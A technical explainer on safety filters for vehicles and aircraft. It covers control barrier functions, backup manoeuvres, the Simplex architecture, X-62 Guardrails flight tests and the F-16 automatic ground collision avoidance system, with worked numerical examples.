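u ≤ −1 + γh/(2x₂)

At x₁ = −10 and x₂ = 2, h is 20 − 4 = 16. With γ = 0.1, the limit is −1 + 1.6/4 = −0.6, so the car must brake at 0.6 or harder. With γ = 0.5, the limit is −1 + 8/4 = 1, which is the car's maximum acceleration, so the filter restricts nothing.

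In ordinary units, this car is 80 m from the wall at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and could stop in 16 m. With γ = 0.1, the filter makes it brake at 4.8 m/s² although it has 64 m to spare. A car at a steady speed first has to brake when the limit on u reaches zero, which happens when its distance from the wall equals its stopping distance plus the distance it covers in 1/γ seconds.

| γ | Extra travel time, 1/γ | Where a car at 16 m/s must start braking |
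|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 s | 176 m from the wall |
| 0.5 | 2 s | 48 m |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 24 m |

All three settings are safe in the model, and they differ only in how early and how gently the filter intervenes. With a small γ, the filter slows the car gradually over a long period, while with a large γ it does not intervene until late and then brakes hard.

At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the input that satisfies the condition and is closest to the driver's request, measured by the squared difference. With γ = 0.1 in the state above, a driver who asks for an acceleration of 0.3 gets −0.6, and one who asks for −0.8 gets −0.8. With one input, the filter simply takes the smaller of the request and the limit. An aircraft has several inputs, so the filter can change one more in order to change another less. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulate such a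 filter in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They give each input a weight because changes in roll rate and forward acceleration have different units and no natural common scale.

Hobbs and colleagues compared a barrier filter with one that switches straight to full braking. In both simulations, the car started at rest 1.75 units from a wall, and its primary controller commanded full acceleration throughout. The barrier filter reduced the acceleration gradually and kept the car slightly further inside the safe set than the braking filter did.

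### When the controls are too weak

The car's filter always has a solution because h describes the largest safe set. Full braking keeps dh/dt at zero, and −γh is never positive inside the set, so full braking always satisfies the condition. Engineers rarely have such an h for a real vehicle.

A designer who knows only the constraint set might use h = d, the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the barrier condition becomes a speed limit, v ≤ γd. A common next step is to use the margin below this limit, γd − v, as a new safety function, because its rate of change does depend on braking. Molnar and colleagues call the result a high-order control barrier function.

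With γ = 0.5, the speed in metres per second must stay at or below half the distance in metres, so a car 80 m from the wall may travel at 40 m/s. At that speed, the limit falls by 20 m/s every second, but braking can reduce the car's speed by only 8 m/s every second, so no permitted input satisfies the condition. The car needs 100 m to stop and will hit the wall, although it was obeying the rule a moment earlier.

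*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that when inputs are limited, the constraint set may contain states where no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition. An engineer can cap the command at what the actuators can deliver, or let the optimisation violate the barrier condition when no permitted input satisfies it. Molnar and colleagues point out that both methods lose the formal guarantee. In their simulations, they tuned the controllers to keep the inputs within reasonable limits and left a proper treatment of the problem for later work.

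One solution is to simulate a backup manoeuvre before it is needed. The engineer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking, and a backup set, which is a small set of states that the controller is known to keep the vehicle inside. For a car approaching a wall, the backup set could be all states in which the car is stopped in front of it. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that finding such a set is often much easier than proving that the whole constraint set is invariant. While the vehicle moves, the computer repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time T. The state counts as safe if the simulated vehicle stays in the constraint set throughout and ends in the backup set.

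For a car 100 m from the wall at 30 m/s, simulated braking brings it to rest after 3.75 seconds with 44 m to spare, so the state passes if T is 4 seconds. If T is 3 seconds, the car is still moving at 6 m/s when the simulation ends, so the state fails even though it is safe. More safe states therefore pass with a longer simulation. With T = 0, only states already in the backup set pass, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes.

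This method needs no formula for the edge of the safe set and no grid. It also guarantees that the filter has a solution, because the backup controller respects the input limits and its command is always available. The filter can still choose whichever permitted input is closest to the request. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) found that a well-chosen backup controller gives a safe set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. However, *Braking within Barriers* (2025) names finding a valid pair of backup set and backup controller as the main difficulty.

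The optimisation also requires calculating how a small change in the current state would alter the whole simulated manoeuvre. For a model with n variables, this adds n² quantities to track during every simulation, or 64 when n is eight.

### Flight tests on the X-62 VISTA

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. The team believes this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They made five flights with the Air Force's Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. In 14 planned trials with set conditions, called test points, a human pilot tried to break the safety limits.

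Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre using a simplified eight-variable model of the aircraft. The manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. A level turn leads away from a forbidden area without approaching the floor or the ceiling. The wings need more lift to hold altitude in a steeper bank, so the pilot feels a greater load. In a steady level turn at a bank angle of φ, the load is 1/cos φ times normal gravity, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75.

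To avoid the extra calculations that the optimisation requires, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the worst safety margin along the simulated manoeuvre, and β is a positive number that sets how close to the limit the system begins to act. When βh is 5, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot has almost full control. When βh is 1, λ is 0.37, so if the pilot commands 0.2 g and the backup command is 1 g, the result is about 0.5 g. At h = 0 the aircraft follows only the backup command. Because that command keeps the aircraft in the safe set, Singletary and colleagues can prove that the blend does too.

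The drawback is that λ depends on the aircraft's state but not on the pilot's request. Near a limit, the blend therefore dilutes safe requests as well as dangerous ones, whereas the optimisation would leave a safe request unchanged.

#### Load and altitude limits

In the first test the system had to keep the load between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Singletary and colleagues capped the commanded load instead of using a barrier function, because in their model the real load follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots it. In flight, the measured load overshot the limits by a fraction of a g. The cap worked as intended, but the model of the actuators was too simple. A margin inside the limits or a more detailed model could remove the overshoots.

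The altitude test used a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The pilot started just under 21,000 ft, then tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. Throughout the test, λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned the nose away from the ceiling, λ dropped quickly to zero.

The system began to intervene relatively far above the floor, restricting the pilot more than safety required. While the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft also bobbed gently for about 50 seconds as λ rose and fell and control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A blend that gave the backup more control near the limit would have reduced the bobbing, but the team prioritized leaving the pilot enough control there.

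#### Forbidden airspace and combined limits

A geofence is a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the line. After about 25 seconds, the system's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the system banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the line. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side, but with λ close to 1, the aircraft barely rolled and stayed on its path.

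Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the geofence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach both it and the floor at about the same time. The system banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to pull up as it turned. The pilot then took over and ended the test. In another, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence. The pilot flew away, turned back for a second attempt while descending, and pulled up hard on reaching the floor. The system allowed the pull-up but capped the commanded load at 4 g. In a third test, the pilot repeated such attempts for ten minutes, and the aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the floor.

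Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the load limits held only to within a fraction of a g. The pilot's deliberate attacks make this stronger evidence than the same number of routine flights. But the sample is small, and the floor was imaginary, thousands of feet above the ground. The formal guarantee applies to the simplified model, which leaves out wind and treats airspeed as fixed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

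## Recovery conditions and the switch to a backup controller

Guardrails blends the pilot's command with a backup command, whereas the older Simplex architecture switches outright from one controller to another. Simplex has three parts: a high-performance primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. The rule depends on the recovery region, the states from which the backup controller succeeds without letting the vehicle enter the failure set. The switch must happen while the vehicle is still in this region.

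### Upgrading software while the machine runs

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the machine. In the 1990s, many operators of large industrial processes kept outdated computers running because shutting down to install a new program was often too expensive and a faulty program could be disastrous. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented a way to install a new controller while the process runs, and demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which chipmakers use to coat silicon wafers with thin films. The old controller stays on as the backup. If the new controller drives the process towards the edge of the backup's recovery region, the backup takes over, and the engineers can correct the new program and try again.

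*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), by the same team, says the technique came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) calls the controllers analytically redundant, meaning they may issue different commands but should meet the same essential requirements. By 1999, a project called INSERT had applied the technique to military avionics software.

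Lui Sha, a member of the team, generalised the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Suppose a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a short checker confirms that every item is still there and in the right order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead. The result is correct even if the fast program has errors.

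Another approach to software reliability is to divide the budget among several independently written versions. Foo's presentation of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* reports Sha's finding that this can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions are combined. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters more than the number of versions.

A vehicle's motion can't be undone, and by the time a monitor detects that the primary controller has failed, a crash may be unavoidable. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup controller could still recover.

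### A recovery region from a Lyapunov function

One way to find a recovery region is to use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the desired resting point and positive elsewhere, and it falls as the system moves under the backup controller. A system that starts below a given level therefore stays below it, so all the states with values below that level form an invariant set.

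Hobbs and colleagues give an example that amounts to a block sliding along a line. Its position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller sets the acceleration to −x₁ − x₂, which pulls the block towards the centre like a spring and slows it like a damper. Their Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the backup controller, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

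This is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so a block that starts in the ellipse stays there.

| Position | Velocity | V | Certified? | Under the backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | yes | stays within the limits |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.083 | no | stays within the limits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.025 | no | goes past the limit on position |

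All of these states satisfy the constraints. The last one leads to a violation under any controller, because with an acceleration of at most 1 the block needs a distance of 0.405 to stop and has only 0.1 left. The block at rest at 0.95 is safe, since the backup controller pulls it straight back, but V is too conservative to prove it. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square.

The proof also has to account for the limits on the controls. Near parts of the ellipse's edge, the formula −x₁ − x₂ gives an acceleration of up to about 1.27, but the maximum is 1. The region is still valid in this case, because V falls throughout the ellipse even if the controller caps its command at 1. With a maximum of 0.5, V would rise at some points on the edge, and the certified region would have to be smaller.

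Under the simplest switching rule, the backup controller takes over when 1 − V falls to a small margin. Hobbs and colleagues print this inequality backwards, which would put the backup controller in charge in the middle of the ellipse and the primary controller at the edge, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the opposite.

The margin has to cover the most that V can rise between two checks. Inside the ellipse, a primary controller using full acceleration can raise V by up to about 2.8 per unit of time. A monitor that checks every 0.05 units therefore needs a margin of about 0.14, so the backup controller must take over when V reaches 0.86.

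### Regions computed in advance and recoveries simulated in flight

A monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight, as Guardrails and the F-16's ground collision avoidance system do. A simulation of the block at rest at 0.95 would show it moving into the ellipse without breaking a limit, so the monitor could accept this state even though it fails V ≤ 1. Hobbs and colleagues call a region explicit if it is written down in advance and implicit if it is defined by simulated recoveries.

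The recovery region depends on which manoeuvre the engineers choose. In another of their examples, a vehicle moves at constant speed and must stay on one side of a straight line. It can't stop, so its backup manoeuvre is to circle left forever at a fixed turning rate. Let x₁ be the distance from the line, in units of the circle's radius, and x₂ the heading, measured anticlockwise from the direction that leads straight away from the line. The smallest distance during the manoeuvre is x₁ − sin x₂ − 1, and the state is recoverable if this is zero or positive.

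Suppose the turning radius is 1 km. An aircraft flying straight at the line needs 1 km of room to turn left. One flying parallel to the line needs no room if a left turn takes it away from the line, but 2 km if it takes it towards the line. When a left turn would take it towards the line, a right turn would need no room. A backup controller that could turn either way would therefore have a larger recovery region, which is one advantage of the rule in Guardrails that picks the shorter turn.

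Regions computed in advance need little computing power on board, but they are hard to compute for complicated vehicles and often much smaller than they could be. Simulating a recovery is usually manageable even for a complicated vehicle, because the computer only has to follow one path. The monitor can also update the simulation when a new obstacle appears or the vehicle's load changes, without recomputing a whole region.

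Simulation errors grow with the length of the recovery. Suppose the model overestimates a car's braking by 0.4 m/s². After two seconds of braking, the predicted position is wrong by 0.8 m, and after five seconds by 5 m. The simulation also checks the vehicle only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such checks good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest smaller time steps or an added margin where they aren't.

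Most of these simulations must still end in a backup set, and a larger set allows shorter simulations. The set might be a circular holding path for a fixed-wing aircraft or a group of safe orbits for a spacecraft. A single path has no width, so the slightest disturbance pushes the vehicle off it. The backup controller must therefore be able to steer the vehicle back to the path, or engineers must prove that a wider region around the path is safe.

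### Deciding before the next check

The two approaches can work together. Yang, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the recovery region in advance, using a barrier certificate for the vehicle under its backup controller. At each check, the monitor predicts every state the vehicle could reach before the next check under the primary controller's current command. The primary controller stays in charge only if two conditions hold:

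1. No state the vehicle could pass through before the next check is in the failure set.
2. Every state it could be in at the next check is in the recovery region.

The proof is by induction. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If both conditions hold, it will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If either fails, the backup controller takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state.

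Suppose the car is approaching the wall at 30 m/s and the monitor checks every half-second. The car needs 56 m to stop, but the monitor usually has to act while the car is still farther than that from the wall.

| Command until the next check | Distance covered | Speed at the next check | Distance then needed to stop | Switch if the wall is closer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 14 m | 26 m/s | 42 m | 56 m |
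| Hold speed | 15 m | 30 m/s | 56 m | 71 m |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 15.5 m | 32 m/s | 64 m | 79.5 m |

If the monitor has no access to the current command, it has to allow for the worst one, so it would take over at 79.5 m even from a driver who was already braking hard.

Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate for the recovery region, which has to guarantee safety for all time. They use reachability calculations only for the short period between checks, because these usually over-approximate, and the excess tends to grow the longer the period they cover. Optimisation software can return an incorrect certificate because of numerical errors, so Yang and colleagues also check each certificate with a separate solver.

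The method was applied to a water tank and to a car approaching a stop sign. These systems have one and two continuous variables, respectively, and are much simpler than an aircraft. The prediction must also finish before the next check is due. If that isn't possible, the monitor can look up results computed in advance for blocks of similar states. This is faster but more cautious, because each result has to cover the worst state in its block.

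### Switching back and recovery deadlines

A switching rule must also define when the primary controller regains control. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the switch clears. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a decision by a human operator.

Unlatched switching can cause chatter. In the block example, the backup controller takes over at V = 0.86 and V starts to fall. The primary controller then regains control almost at once and may push V back up. This rapid switching wears out actuators and can interrupt other equipment, and in a car the passengers would feel repeated bursts of full braking.

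One remedy is hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. For example, the backup controller could take over at V = 0.86 and keep control until V falls to 0.5. The formula for dV/dt implies that V falls at a rate of at least about a sixth of its current value per unit of time, so recovery takes at most 3.3 units. Engineers can also blend the two commands near the edge, as Guardrails does.

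A proof of safety alone doesn't limit how long recovery takes. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing backup designs guarantee recovery only eventually, and often from a small region. They make the deadline part of the design by requiring V to shrink by at least a fraction α at every time step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − α) × V(current state)

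With α = 0.1, V falls to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps, and with α = 0.2, within 11. If the controller acts ten times a second and V must fall to a tenth within one second, α has to be at least 0.21. The method searches for a controller that meets this requirement and has the largest possible invariant region within the safety limits. These aims can conflict because, from some states, a faster recovery may need stronger commands than the actuators can deliver.

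Adhikary and Dey also use several backup controllers that update at different rates, so the computer can save processing time when a slower one is enough. Switching between rates can make a system unstable even if it is stable at each rate, so their method allows only certain switches. The calculation uses linear models, which approximate most vehicles well only near a chosen operating point. After a large upset, when a quick recovery may matter most, the deadline is therefore less certain.

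### Backup plans from an unverified controller

In the original Simplex, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which can be difficult for nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan before relying on it. At every step:

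1. The primary controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a full plan that should leave the vehicle permanently safe.
3. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the checker keeps the old plan.
4. The vehicle carries out the next command in the stored plan.

Suppose a car 100 m from the wall is moving at 30 m/s and makes a decision every second. The primary controller proposes holding that speed for one second, and the backup controller adds full braking after that. After the first second, the car would have 70 m left and need 56 m to stop, so the checker accepts the plan. A second later, the primary controller again proposes holding speed. This would leave only 40 m, so the checker rejects the new plan. The car follows the stored plan and brakes, even if the backup controller has crashed in the meantime.

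Safety therefore needs only a safe initial plan and a checker that never accepts an unsafe one. A checker that rejected every new plan would meet this requirement, but the primary controller's commands would never be used. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a result they call transparency. The primary controller is never overridden if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

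Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations of F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The primary controller sent each aircraft straight to the far side, and the backup controller used neural networks based on a collision avoidance system for drones. These networks handled only one other aircraft at a time, so each aircraft responded to the most urgent threat. The design had to keep all aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart.

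| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. That simulation had 240 state variables, far too many for any grid calculation, but the checker only had to follow one proposed plan at a time.

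The checker has to finish its simulation before the next command is due. The aircraft chose new commands every two seconds, and on a laptop the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds in sequence, but could take about one second in parallel. A slow check doesn't make the aircraft unsafe, because they can follow their stored plans, but it takes control away from the primary controller. The tests also had no wind, and one program coordinated every aircraft, which isn't possible in real traffic.

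### How far the primary controller can be ignored

All these proofs hold whatever the primary controller commands within its permitted limits, but only if it can't interfere with the parts that protect the vehicle. A faulty controller might crash the operating system it shares with the monitor, or never return a command. Mehmood and colleagues recommend running untrusted controllers on separate hardware and limiting how long the system waits for them.

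Simplex was not designed to tolerate hardware faults, so Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the vehicle's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If a fault weakened the car's brakes, for example, the monitor would switch too late, as it would on a wet road. A faulty sensor can also give the monitor the wrong vehicle state.

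The trusted parts can contain mistakes too. Mehmood and colleagues also simulated robots that had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. Their checker treated two robots as permanently safe at the end of a plan if their straight-line paths would never cross. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass this test but come too close. In the published run with 12 robots, the checker rejected ten plans and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units. The aircraft test avoids this mistake by requiring every pair of aircraft to be moving apart.

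Hobbs and colleagues also require innocuity, meaning that an intervention must not cause unacceptable effects elsewhere. For instance, a recovery that moves a lift car must not start while the doors are open. Several recovery systems can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a design that handles the most urgent threat first may make the aircraft climb to safety but enter the forbidden area. A single system that accounts for both limits could search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but would take longer and cost more to build.

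The risk of a crash depends on how often the backup controller has to take over, even when the proof doesn't depend on the primary controller. Suppose a recovery fails once in every thousand attempts because of wind, worn parts or errors in the model. A vehicle that needs the backup once a year would crash about once in a thousand years of operation, while one that needs it every hour would crash about once every six weeks.

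## How the F-16's ground collision system defines and tests its envelope

In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the primary controller and a fixed manoeuvre is the backup. While the pilot flies, a computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began the manoeuvre at that moment. The flight controls carry out the manoeuvre when further delay would bring the predicted path too close to the ground.

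The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, lists the causes as loss of consciousness under high g, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload.

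*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why the several warning systems on earlier F-16s did not solve the problem of ground collisions. A warning must sound early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when there is no danger, and pilots learn to ignore it. An unconscious pilot cannot hear it. An automatic recovery can start later because it does not need to allow time for the pilot to react.

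### One computing cycle

In the design that Griffin and colleagues describe, each cycle has five steps:

1. The navigation system estimates the aircraft's position and motion, and the program locates the aircraft on a stored map of ground elevation.
2. The program predicts the path of a recovery that begins now. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g.
3. The program reduces the map to a profile of the highest ground ahead.
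4. It compares the predicted path with this profile. If they touch at any point, it requests a recovery. Otherwise, the next cycle begins.
5. The flight controls roll the aircraft upright, pull it clear and return control to the pilot.

For the third step, the program marks out an area of the map, usually a fan with its narrow end at the aircraft's nose. In a turn, the fan extends further towards the inside of the turn. In a steep dive, the area is an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The program divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground to compare with the predicted path. This method is cautious, because it treats a hill at the edge of the fan as if it were straight ahead.

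The path must also clear the ground by a set distance, called the buffer. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) defines an ideal recovery as one in which the aircraft just reaches the top of the buffer at its lowest point, with at least one control at its maximum until then. An aircraft that stays well above the buffer began its recovery too early. If it pulls up gently, the pilot may feel that the intervention was unnecessary, since a harder pull could have started later.

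The software that commands the recovery sometimes has to cancel the pilot's inputs, so a fault in it could cause a crash. Griffin and colleagues therefore require it to meet the certification standard for flight-critical software and to run on redundant computers. The map and the path prediction can run on ordinary avionics, because monitors in the flight control system check that both are working. If they are not, the system becomes inactive. The pilot can end a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system. A disoriented pilot can also start one by hand.

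### How much height a recovery takes

Suppose an aircraft with its wings level is diving at an angle γ below the horizontal, at a constant speed V. The load factor N is the lift divided by the weight, so N = 5 in a 5 g pull. Part of the lift only holds the aircraft up against gravity. The rest bends its path upwards at the rate

g(N − cos γ)/V

Meanwhile, the aircraft loses height at the rate V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle. Adding this up from the start of the pull until the aircraft is level gives

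height lost = (V²/g) × ln((N − cos γ)/(N − 1))

At 200 m/s, or about 390 knots, V²/g is 4,077 m. For a 45° dive and a 5 g pull, the logarithm is ln(4.293/4) = 0.0707, so the aircraft loses about 288 m of altitude. Each second of delay before the pull adds 200 × sin 45° = 141 m to that loss.

| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull | Height lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 134 m | 100 m |
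| 200 m/s | 45° | 288 m | 141 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 480 m | 173 m |
| 300 m/s | 45° | 648 m | 212 m |

The height lost in the pull grows with the square of the speed, like the stopping distance of the car. In the 45° dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft loses almost as much height during a two-second delay as during the whole pull.

The aircraft must also roll upright first. Suppose this takes one second and the buffer is 50 m. Over flat ground, the recovery must begin at a height of at least 288 + 141 + 50 = 479 m. An aircraft at 1,000 m in the same dive has (1,000 − 479)/141 = 3.7 seconds of time available, which is the time left before it must begin its recovery to clear the ground, here by the 50 m buffer.

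On uneven ground, the lowest point of the recovery path may not be the most dangerous one. The table shows a recovery that begins 500 m above a plain, first with nothing ahead and then with a 100 m high ridge about 460 m in front of the aircraft.

| Distance ahead | Height of the predicted path | Clearance above the buffer, flat plain | Clearance above the buffer, with the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
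| 140 m (end of the roll) | 359 m | 309 m | 309 m |
| 460 m | 147 m | 97 m | −3 m |
| 850 m (lowest point) | 71 m | 21 m | 21 m |

Over the flat plain, the smallest clearance is 21 m, so the system can wait at most another 0.15 seconds. With the ridge, the smallest clearance is −3 m, so the recovery should already have begun.

A program that ran ten times a second would have to allow for the 14 m the aircraft descends between checks. The formula also assumes that the aircraft reaches the full 5 g immediately. If the load took half a second to build up, the aircraft could lose up to 70 m more altitude. The buffer has to cover any such effect that the path prediction leaves out.

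### A safe set that nobody writes down

For any state of the aircraft, let h be the smallest clearance above the buffer along the simulated recovery. The recovery region is the set of states where h is zero or positive. The function h has no manageable formula, because it depends on the height of every hill the aircraft might fly over. But a computer can find the sign of h for any state by simulating one recovery and comparing it with the map. The region is therefore implicit, in Hobbs and colleagues' terms, and the program and map together are in effect the specification.

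The region is smaller than the largest safe set because it ignores every escape except a single straight pull-up. An aircraft flying up a narrow valley might be able to turn round even if it could no longer climb over the ridge ahead, yet the system would treat that state as unrecoverable. The F-16 can pull hard and climb steeply, so the region leaves out few states from which it could escape. For an aircraft with less power, it would leave out many more.

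A safe set in the strict sense must also keep the aircraft safe for all time, but the simulated recovery covers only a few seconds and a limited stretch of map. Once the aircraft is climbing clear of that stretch, the pilot takes over again and the checks continue. After that, the aircraft stays safe only if another recovery is possible whenever it needs one.

### From a research aircraft to the fleet

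Engineers built the first version in the mid-1980s for an experimental F-16, to protect the crew during tests of an automated attack system. It measured height with a radar altimeter, which detects the ground directly below the aircraft but not a mountain ahead. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says the system worked but that data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft.

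Griffin and colleagues describe the later steps. In 1992, engineers replaced the radar altimeter with a digital elevation map, which let the system predict a collision whichever way the aircraft was pointing. The United States and Sweden began a joint programme in 1997 to adapt the system for the wider F-16 fleet and Sweden's Gripen fighters. According to *F-16 Reference*, the team made 29 flights in autumn 1998 with more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. But the system needed new computers and avionics that were too expensive at the time. The Air Force upgraded much of its F-16 fleet between 2000 and 2005, after which the system could run on the aircraft's existing hardware.

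In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered a 50% cut in fatal aircraft accidents. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) reports that the council set up in response concluded that training could do no more to prevent ground collisions. A new development project followed. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by Skoog, counts seven accidents and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented.

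According to NLR, the system finally won approval on the argument that it saved money. Skoog put the return at 23 to 1, while Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports an estimate of $65 worth of aircraft saved for every dollar spent. The first operational F-16s received the system in autumn 2014, and the F-35 followed in 2019.

The 2014 version needed a digital flight control computer. Griffin and colleagues estimated that about 1,400 older F-16s worldwide had analogue computers, which have no software to modify. They solved this by putting a digital processor into a spare slot in each of the analogue computer's four redundant branches. The processors add recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these reach the analogue circuits. The circuits that keep the aircraft stable need no changes, so engineers have much less to recertify.

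### What the flight tests can establish

The main test programme ended in autumn 2010 with its 103rd flight. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over those flights, with no failures. Edwards Air Force Base gives a total of more than 2,000 for the project, which may include recoveries that pilots started by hand. Test pilots chose the dives in advance and flew them in aircraft that engineers were watching closely, so the recoveries were not a random sample of real emergencies. If the 1,670 recoveries had been such a sample, the absence of failures would put the true failure rate below about one in 560, with 95% confidence.

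Griffin and colleagues report that the tests showed the system would prevent every type of F-16 ground collision on record in which the landing gear was up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Both are estimates of how the system would have performed in past accidents.

An aircraft that begins its recovery while h is zero or positive will clear the ground, provided that the map and position are right and the aircraft follows the predicted path. This guarantee follows from the definition of h and needs no flight test. Most of the evidence on whether these conditions hold on a real aircraft comes from the tests. Altunkaya and Ozkol found no unclassified study that covers every requirement for such a system, including keeping the aircraft within its structural limits.

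### The rescue of May 2016 and the count of saves

On 5 May 2016, the system saved a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness in an F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. He and his instructor were with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron in Tucson, Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student was turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots when he passed out. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from his own aircraft, called on him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 ft. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

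The aircraft was losing at least 900 ft (274 m) a second on average, so the instructor's three calls took only about four seconds. If the dive was at 60°, the aircraft was flying at nearly 320 m/s, and a 5 g pull would have used about 1,200 m (3,900 ft) of altitude. The time available to start a recovery would therefore have run out while the aircraft was still far above the desert. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts a pilot's total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, which is longer than the aircraft would have taken to reach the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, this student regained consciousness sooner, during the recovery, and pulled harder, which would have given him more clearance than the system had predicted.

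By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and Airman Magazine counted three confirmed saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The Air Force still uses the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components at Holloman Air Force Base in March 2026.

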